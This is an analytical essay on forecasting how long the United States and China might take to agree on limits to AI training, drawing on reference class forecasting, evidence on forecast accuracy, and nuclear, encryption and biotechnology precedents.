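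Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the partial test ban less than two months later, but SALT I only after almost nine years. A hotline costs little and limits nobody's weapons, so agreeing to one is weak evidence of when a government will accept limits.

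Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed to establish minimum guardrails. The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

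The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). In two years, the promise of human control expanded from covering nuclear weapons to covering military decisions in general. It still has no published terms and no verification, and it does not restrict how companies train their models, which is the subject of CHARTS.

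Guest's four-year figure does not apply to limits that AI companies might agree among themselves, because all five reference classes consist of agreements that governments made. Far fewer people may also need to be alarmed before companies reach a deal. According to *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, only the companies' leaders might have to be convinced.

### Has the clock started?

Guest's forecast counts four years from the risk awareness moment, so it gives a calendar date only if that moment has happened and can be dated. If it came with the Washington summit of September 2026, the median date for a signed agreement is September 2030, provided that serious talks begin. The chance of a signature before 2030 is then about 13% once the 40% is included.

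Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council, and the two presidents discussed superintelligence in person. The Center for American Progress thinks a letter about the dangers, signed by people who build the most advanced models, should get the attention of policymakers in both countries.

The evidence against it is stronger. Guest uses "extreme measures" mainly for measures that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, or that people would widely see as a heavy burden. Nothing agreed so far comes close to that. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down". Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted before the Washington summit that it would produce little agreement. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal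 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen. The American president also opposes global rules on principle, which is hard to reconcile with a moment after which Washington would seriously consider banning some training runs.

Guest thought a risk awareness moment in one of the two countries might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return for joining. Xi's repeated calls for human control could be a sign that China is closer to such a moment. But Chinese leaders have not said they would admit foreign inspectors to data centres, and a government that is behind in the technology has other reasons to want its rival to slow down.

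The question is hard to settle because the definition requires only that extreme measures become possible. The moment may already have come even if no government has adopted one. An analyst who identifies the moment of alarm only after a government acts will miss every alarm that led to no action, and so will underestimate the time between alarm and action.

Some critics object to any plan that waits for such a moment. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, writes that people often defend politically impossible proposals by promising that some AI-driven event will change the politics. He draws a comparison with France before 1940, which had been thoroughly warned about Germany and built a line of fortifications that German forces then went around. An alarmed government may likewise adopt a measure that no longer fits the danger.

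Guest partly agrees. Leaders who understand the risks might decide that the benefits are worth them, or might want an agreement and fail to get one because neither country trusts the other to comply. Time could also be short, since AI capable enough to frighten governments may be almost capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments that become alarmed late might have one or two years to reach an agreement, and the fitted distribution puts the chance of reaching one that quickly at 2% or less.

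A forecaster can avoid dating the moment by counting from the start of formal talks, which is much easier to observe. No formal talks on limits to AI training have begun. The September dialogue is for exchanging views, and Brookings recommends that a dialogue of this kind not be a negotiation. The 4.5-year average therefore has no start date yet, and none of Guest's five classes can be used to estimate how long governments will take to begin talks.

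## How well forecasts from past cases perform

Nobody can score Guest's forecast yet, because the four years have not begun. But people have used past cases to forecast other things, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. The longest records come from construction, where people can settle most disputes about the outcome by looking at the final bill.

### Project planning

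The Israeli textbook team is the most famous example of the outside view but a poor test of it, since it was a single project and Fox was quoting figures from memory. Kahneman argues more modestly that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is not even close. The team went wrong partly because it wrote the easier chapters first, while enthusiasm was high, and assumed the rest would go as fast. Treaty drafters can make the same mistake. The delegates who have agreed on 90.6% of a report on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention probably left the hardest paragraphs until last.

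The team also discussed the outside view for only a few minutes before carrying on as before. By the time they finished the book, the ministry had lost interest, and nobody used it.

Flyvbjerg, whose method British transport planners adopted in 2004, has far more cases, with a sample of 258 transport projects (167 roads, 58 rail projects, and 33 bridges and tunnels). On average, costs in all three categories ran well over the forecasts. The first two columns of figures below come from Flyvbjerg, and the last two follow from them.

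| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation | Typical error of the original forecast | Typical error after adding the average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 59 | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 71 | 62 |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 36 | 30 |

The typical error here is the root mean square, √(average² + standard deviation²), in percentage points. Adding the average overrun to a forecast removes the average term and leaves only the standard deviation. This cuts the typical error by 35% for railways but by only 12% for bridges and tunnels, whose overruns vary enormously. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the correction is tested on the same projects used to calculate it.

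Planners have traditionally added a fixed margin, often 10%, rather than one based on past cases, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. The average rail overrun is much larger, at 44.7%. Cost forecasts did not improve over 70 years, and none of the several hundred that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed had used a reference class.

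Railways also cost more than forecast and carried, on average, 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. A treaty can similarly arrive later and control less than its sponsors promised, and a forecast of its date doesn't cover how much it will control.

A planner who wants a safe budget has to allow for more than the average overrun. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) found that planners of a British underground railway have to add 68% to their estimate to keep the risk of an overrun to 10%. The equivalent for a treaty is the time by which nine in ten comparable efforts had succeeded. There is no such time for Fox's textbook teams, because 40% of them never finished.

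Estimates of rare outcomes also need large reference classes. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) uses the costs and completion times of 25 finished roads, so its estimate of the overrun that only one road in ten exceeds depends on two or three roads.

These figures show that ordinary forecasts are biased, but they do not show that reference class forecasts are better. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used real projects to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible courses for a project, and earned value management, which extrapolates from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the method on durations,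 though it concerns projects whose managers had already decided to build something.

In one experiment, new college students who were asked to predict their results expected, on average, to beat 84% of their peers, which can't be true of a whole group. Another group first had to report their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their expectations were 20% lower, but still overconfident. Flyvbjerg cites the experiment as evidence for the outside view, and it suggests that considering other people's records reduces overconfidence even when it doesn't eliminate it.

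Some researchers are sceptical of the method. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a study of an Australian road authority, found little evidence on the method's accuracy and noted how hard it is to collect enough similar projects. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, which followed a budgeting process that used the method, argues that attempts to remove bias outright are futile because bias is part of how a project comes to seem worth costing. This is a warning about using the method inside an organisation, where whoever writes the original estimate could lower it in anticipation of the correction.

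### Base rates in political forecasting

Treaties are more like elections and wars than like tunnels, so forecasts of political events are a closer comparison. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested such forecasts since the 1980s. In his early studies, experts predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators struggled to beat both the base rate (how often such events happen) and specialists from other fields. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes these results. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened from one year to five, at a rate that varied by region and subject.

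Tetlock's later tournaments, the Good Judgment Project, produced the "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting political events. But most of the questions had horizons of one to six months (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). A method that works over six months may not work over the twenty years a treaty can take.

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, one forecaster predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 could be checked. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. A prediction that AI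 will be "under control" by 2040 would also be too vague to score unless the forecaster stated a degree of control.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, one of the studies that Muehlhauser found inadequate, Kott and Perconti (2018) judged the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 to be "respectably high." But they scored the forecasts two years before the target date. More importantly for treaties, knowing what weapons will exist is little help in predicting whether governments will agree to limit them.

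### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast over much longer periods, and he could score their answers in 2022. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

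Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Subject | Horizon | Share of cases that changed | Score of the base rate | Score of non-specialists | Score of specialists |
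|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's scores got worse with time, partly because little changes at first and a forecaster can score well by predicting no change. Comparing each score with the base rate's allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat the base rate by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, the forecasters beat it by about a third at five and ten years but by only about 12% at 25. Apparently, political foresight can last for decades on some subjects but not on others.

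The base rate in the table also has an unfair advantage because it uses the frequencies that Tetlock's team observed afterwards, so no other constant probability could have scored better. People who knew about the individual countries still beat it, which seems to support the inside view.

But a better reference class might have captured much of that knowledge. Tetlock's team gives five examples of countries with weapons programmes under way (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya), and two of the five later tested a bomb. A forecast that gave each of these five a 40% chance and the other 16 candidates zero would have scored about 0.06 on the 1997 questions at 25 years, close to the specialists' 0.05. That forecast also uses hindsight, but its score suggests that specialists did well partly because they knew which class each country belonged in.

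The nuclear result is less solid than it looks in the table. It depends on 15 specialists and only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the period was calm. They also calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out after 1997, the specialists would have had the worse record on that question, because they thought it less likely than others did. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, they call the specialists' success at 25 years a surprise.

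The study also found a common error in how people extend a forecast over time. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly chance of an event compounds to 63% over a century. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their figures for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant yearly rate implies. Similarly, in August 2025 Metaculus users gave a US–China treaty a 16% chance before 2030 and a 25% chance before 2035, when a constant rate would imply about 31% by the later date. They may have expected the rate to fall or failed to compound it.

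### Forecasts of AI progress

The pace of AI progress has lately been harder to forecast than political change. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

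| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
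| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) missed by less on mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant rate, that implies about a 5% chance of it happening within ten months, as it did. One such miss could be chance, but nearly all the misses in the table are in the same direction. They are not independent, though, since the same few models produced most of the results.

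Some forecasts have also been more accurate than Todd's examples suggest. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close. The least accurate forecast was for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters predicted 62% and models scored 82%.

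Todd's explanation of the errors is a problem for anyone who relies on the outside view. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is roughly what Kahneman and Tversky's correction recommends when r is 0.5. These forecasts were wrong because the change in pace was real. Moving a forecast towards the historical average makes it more accurate when recent results are partly luck, but less accurate when the underlying process has changed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though some of the experts he consulted deny that there is a problem.

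Technology can advance faster than forecast while society changes at about the expected pace. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect yet on national income or employment, and Todd finds that they were right. Technical progress that outpaces forecasts therefore doesn't show that institutions will also move faster than expected. A company can train and test a model without outside approval, while a treaty needs the consent of rival governments.

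Whether an agreement comes in time depends on how fast AI advances relative to diplomacy. FrontierMath scores arrived more than three years before Todd expected them. If governments thought they had six years for serious talks but had only three, the chance of finishing in time would drop from 83% to 25% on the curve fitted to Guest's forecast, even with diplomats working as fast as before. Rapid progress might also frighten them into working faster, but Todd's scores provide no evidence on that.

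### How much carries over to treaties

| Condition | Transport projects | Political tournaments | Control of a technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Dozens to hundreds | Dozens of questions at a time | A handful, several from one rivalry |
| Outcome | Final cost, opening date | Mostly clear, by design | Disputed, because control comes in degrees |
| Time to a result | Years | Mostly one to six months, occasionally 25 years | Years to many decades |

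A forecaster can use a reference class without quick feedback if there is a good record of past cases. Transport planners do so even though they, like treaty forecasters, wait years for results. But testing whether the forecasts are accurate requires quick feedback, and the lack of it is a serious problem for treaty forecasting.

It takes roughly twenty completed forecasts to tell a reliable analyst from an overconfident one. Suppose one analyst's 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, and another's only 60% of the time. A test that requires at least 16 of 20 ranges to contain the outcome would pass the first analyst about 96% of the time and the second about 5%. By Wan and colleagues' count, governments reached only two new agreements with independent verification in the 2010s. At that pace, the test would take a century. This estimate doesn't count forecasts about talks that fail.

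Forecasters can test the method on old negotiations instead. The global trade rounds allow a small trial. Imagine that before each round after the first, somebody had predicted that it would last as long as the average of all the earlier ones:

| Round | Forecast (months) | Actual (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 7 |
| Fourth | 6 | 16 |
| Fifth | 8 | 22 |
| Sixth | 11 | 37 |
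| Seventh | 15 | 74 |
| Eighth | 24 | 91 |
| Doha | 32 | Over 300, with no overall agreement |

Seven of the eight forecasts are too short, and each of the last six is too short by a factor of more than 2.6. Using the length of the previous round as the forecast would have been closer all six times. By averaging over a trend, forecasters underestimated how fast AI was advancing, and they would have overestimated how fast trade talks moved. Both errors would lead a government to think it had more time than it did.

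AI systems may eventually make such tests cheaper. Several have probably matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But most of the useful questions about treaties are conditional, such as how long governments would take to reach one if they became alarmed. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse at these than the best humans. Guest's four-year estimate is also conditional, so it can't be checked if serious talks never begin.

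The argument for starting a forecast from past cases applies fairly well to treaties. Planners underestimated costs for 70 years, in several kinds of project, and negotiators have the same reasons for optimism. However, the average cost overrun on railways, 44.7%, can't be used to set the size of the correction for treaties. Results for the few written treaty deadlines vary widely, since the Oslo Process met its deadline while the safeguards agreements took about six times as long as the NPT allowed.

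Forecasters should also keep their ranges wide. If forecasts for 33 bridges and tunnels are still typically off by 62 percentage points after correction, there is no reason to expect a narrow range from a few treaties that differ far more from one another.

It is less clear how much weight to give specialists. Their forecasts were clearly more accurate than the base rate on nuclear proliferation but no more accurate than other forecasters' on borders, and nobody has tested whether arms control experts can predict how long negotiations will take. A tournament could begin to test this with questions that resolve within a year or two, such as when formal talks will open, whether a joint draft will appear, and whether either side will accept a trial inspection.

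## Choosing comparable cases and the errors that follow from poor choices

Even a well-tested method gives a poor forecast if it draws on the wrong cases. Transport planners mostly agree that a new railway should be compared with other railways, but an AI agreement could be compared with nuclear treaties, trade deals, environmental protocols or scientists' safety rules, and how long these took differs by decades.

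### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he could conclude from one figure that he should avoid Madeira and from the other that he should move there. More data on either group would not settle the matter, because the uncertainty is about which figure applies to him.

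The 20th-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. A forecaster who narrows a class of treaties quickly runs out of cases. Only a handful of agreements have required rival great powers to admit inspectors, and of those perhaps only the Chemical Weapons Convention also reached deep into private industry.

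A poorly matched class can still be the better choice if it is large. If durations in any class have a standard deviation of three years, the average of four perfectly matched cases has a typical error of 3 ÷ √4 = 1.5 years. The average of 100 cases from a broader class has a sampling error of only 3 ÷ √100 = 0.3 years, plus any error from the mismatch. The broad class is more accurate as long as the mismatch error is below √(1.5² − 0.3²), or about 1.5 years. Nobody can measure that error without good data on the narrow class, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

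Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as one for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects rival theories, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling a number a personal judgement. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "A 50% chance of a treaty within four years" would then need a condition, such as "if the talks go the way US–Russian arms talks have gone". Hájek concedes that people who have to act must still choose a condition.

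*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that people who make many predictions at once can reduce the problem with purely statistical tools, although those tools can't solve it for an individual case. Choosing a reference class is easier for an insurer, who can check a classification against thousands of policies, than for a treaty forecaster, who usually has one negotiation to predict.

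### Reference class tennis

In 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether anyone could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought not, because no past situation was similar enough. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that useful comparisons don't need near-identical cases. One could, for example, collect predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, then count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that if the class of comparable cases isn't obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

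Yudkowsky later called the problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Another blogger had classed the arrival of self-improving AI with supposedly always false prophecies of a new world, a class that implies nothing will happen. Hanson had classed it with past jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life, which implies a complete transformation. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged in the class that matches the outcome.

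Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for cases like homework, where the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. If a student has repeatedly planned to finish about ten days early and then finished one day early, the next assignment will probably go the same way. Hanson replied that inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that people who disagree should compare the track records of the concepts they rely on.

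The homework test is useful for treaties, but passing it doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. An AI agreement is hardly more different from the ban on cluster munitions than that ban is from the aviation convention, so it could arguably join the six earlier case histories. But those cases took between three and 82 years to go from recognition of the danger to a binding rule, so they narrow a forecast very little. The 20 American trade deals would give a much narrower range, but an AI agreement clearly doesn't belong with them.

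Some forecasters have also stretched the term "outside view" to include extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models or distrusting claims that sound strange. These can all be sensible, but the evidence from construction projects supports only using statistics from a class of similar cases. It doesn't support a comparison with a single episode, such as the Baruch Plan, which is an analogy. Some forecasters would rather drop the term and name the specific method.

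An analogy also brings assumptions about the remedy. *AI is Like…* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI. Calling AI a product suggests product safety rules, while comparing it to nuclear weapons as a strategic asset draws attention to rivalry and proliferation, and calling it the new electricity draws attention to its spread through the economy. The analogies also suggest different durations, because a legislature can write product rules in a few years, limits on nuclear arms took decades, and no government has sought a treaty to limit electricity.

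Maas warns that several analogies are always available and that any of them can hide an important trait. But the influence of analogies has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "virus" favored public-health measures more than those who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

### What the nuclear analogy can and can't supply

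The nuclear analogy has attracted enough research to need a review of its own. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations for AI. Forty-three works did, and Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

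- The early development of a powerful technology. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that developers could not rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last moment.
- International security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction to AI, with rivals deterring each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening the data centres it would need.
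- International institutions and agreements. Many works take the IAEA as a model, and most of them also stress its limits.
- Domestic safety regulation. Several works borrow from nuclear power, where an operator has to show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz argues that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology can help even though critics often say the two are too different, because researchers mostly use it in ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how the two rivalries differ, and they draw warnings from what failed. They can also discuss bold proposals more easily, since serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

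RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) is a good example of using history as a warning. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, so rivals will probably reject an AI proposal that does the same. They also argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable, and that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

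Hatz's defence is convincing for those purposes, though her sample can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because the selection rules favour authors who found a lesson in it. The defence doesn't extend to durations. The warning about locking in an advantage holds whether a technology spreads in two years or twenty. But a 23-year forecast requires similar causes of delay, even if the technologies differ.

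A forecaster can look for that kind of similarity one stage at a time. The NPT took 20 months to go from signature to legal force, and other treaties and trade deals took about as long, so that figure is a reasonable guide for AI. The two decades before serious talks depended on the schedule of the Soviet arms build-up, which nothing suggests AI will follow, so they are a poor guide.

Choosing a nuclear date to match the present is just as difficult. Hatz finds that early works mostly compared AI with the 1940s, while recent ones often compare it with the IAEA, the NPT or later arms treaties, and suggests that the best analogy may change faster than researchers can publish. The NPT was signed in 1968, so its equivalent is 23 years away if today corresponds to 1945, but only three years away if today corresponds to 1965.

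### The case against nuclear comparisons

The strongest objections to the nuclear comparison concern how widely people use AI, who makes it and how easily it spreads. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. More companies and ministries therefore stand to lose from limits on AI. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI, so a government may have to control its own industry before it can promise anything to a rival.

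A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control them for long, because smugglers have already moved many to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

The value of AI also rises gradually. Even one outdated nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so the NPT could draw a simple line between countries that had tested one and countries that had not. AI has no such line, at least until somebody builds a superintelligence that gives its owner a lasting lead. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that possibility but consider it unproven. Other critics add that people still disagree about the danger because AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima.

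Nearly all these differences suggest that an AI agreement would take longer or achieve less than the nuclear record implies. The exception is private development, which could make control harder or easier, because a few companies could agree on limits without waiting for a treaty.

Defenders of the comparison think the critics exaggerate some of the contrasts. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, point out that digital technology is physical too, since it needs chips, energy and buildings that governments can monitor and protect. Besides bombs and power stations, the IAEA's work covers medicine, farming and law enforcement, and its inspectors audit private as well as public sites. Mauricio Baker, in one of the works that Hatz reviewed, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with some nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments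 develop the methods early.

The line between safe and dangerous nuclear uses was also never as clear as critics of the analogy assume. Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose from disagreements about where that line was, and that governments settled these disagreements through political, legal and technical negotiation. The dispute over AI's dangers may also be narrowing, now that the American and Chinese presidents have discussed superintelligence in person.

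These replies make a good case that an inspectorate for AI is possible. They give no reason to expect it to take as long as the nuclear one did, and Backovsky and Bryson don't claim that it would.

### RAND's four technologies

People also cite precedents other than nuclear technology. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering on the features that seem to matter most for control.

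| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe biotechnology policy around the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975. The "no" for military uses is doubtful even for that period, because the Soviet weapons programme was adopting the new techniques.

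Vermeer argues that the best historical comparison for AI depends on how AI develops. If AI threatens widespread harm, takes great resources to build and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, then something like the system for controlling nuclear technology could work. If the risks turn out to be small, governments could leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, the best model may be genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies developed norms together.

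Encryption is a cautionary example of that last situation. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption products but could not stop algorithms and free software from spreading, and constitutional protection for speech made the legal basis for controls doubtful. The policy also set national security against the interests of American companies. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the distribution of software or trained models.

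Different parts of AI resemble different historical cases. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which resembles the nuclear case, while copying a finished model is more like copying encryption software. Forecasts for an agreement on training and for one on distribution would therefore need different reference classes.

One technology can supply two opposite precedents. Biologists kept to the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called in 2015 for a halt to changes that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent the scientist to prison for three years. When others called for a new moratorium in 2019, many leading researchers opposed it. Vermeer attributes the difference between the two cases to a larger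 group of interested people, more commercial money and a dispute about ethics as well as safety. A forecaster who matched cases only by technology would miss these factors.

Vermeer chose the four technologies because influential people were already proposing them as models and because they differ from each other. Those criteria suit a search for lessons, but they don't produce a representative sample. Two of the four also give a forecaster no duration to use, because governments never tried to bring the Internet as a whole under agreed limits and the American attempt to contain encryption failed.

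### Five errors and their remedies

Leaving encryption out because it has no date of success would be selecting cases by their outcome. People who want a body like the IAEA for AI make the same error when they cite the agency because it exists. Few of them mention the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which debated the Baruch Plan. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the commission formally ended in 1952. Counting from that attempt instead of Eisenhower's speech gives one failure, one success and 11 years between the first American proposal and a working agency.

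Forecasters can avoid this problem by defining the class by features that were visible at the start, such as a formal proposal by a great power, and then looking for every case that has them. It also helps to settle the list of cases before looking up any durations. The averages of Guest's five classes range from 2.9 to 9.4 years, so someone who chose a class after seeing these averages could more than triple the estimate.

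Another common error is to count linked cases as if they were independent. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cases and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ten treaties with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is two. Nobody has measured ρ for arms treaties, but it is unlikely to be close to zero for those between Washington and Moscow. A forecaster can instead treat all the treaties from one rivalry as a group, give each group equal weight, and see how much the forecast changes when any one group is left out.

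Mixing start dates can reverse a comparison. The NPT took 23 years from Hiroshima to signature, more than ten times as long as the Oslo Process, which took about two years from Norway's announcement to the signing of the cluster munitions convention. But Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates the start of serious NPT talks to 1965, and counted from then, the NPT took only about a year longer than the Oslo Process. If the count starts when governments first worried about each weapon, the NPT was faster, since concern about cluster munitions goes back to the 1960s. The remedy is to measure every case between the same two events and leave out any case that lacks a date for either event.

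Treating a signature as control makes forecasts too short. In the six case histories, the median time from recognition of the danger to a binding rule is about 30 years, while the Kaplan–Meier median for verified compliance is 91 years, whether or not the partial checks on ozone-depleting chemicals count. Three of the cases (biological weapons, recombinant DNA and cluster munitions) still have no independent verification, so the second estimate treats them as unfinished. Six hand-picked cases can't support a forecast of 91 years, but they do show that the two endpoints need separate estimates. A forecaster interested in verified compliance should therefore record the date of the first independent check and treat a case without one as unfinished.

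Finally, forecasters often take a duration in calendar years from a slower technology and apply it to a faster one. Discussing the IAEA's history, Backovsky and Bryson write that for AI "we cannot wait 12 years". They are probably right, but the number of years doesn't measure how much a technology changes. Between 1947 and 1959, the American nuclear stockpile doubled about nine times, or once every 16 months. If some metric of AI's power doubled every six months, it would double nine times in four and a half years.

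It would be just as wrong to conclude that diplomats will need only four and a half years, since legislatures don't ratify treaties faster because chips have improved. The better method is to forecast the diplomacy in calendar years and calculate separately how far the technology will move in the meantime. If talks take T years and the technology doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

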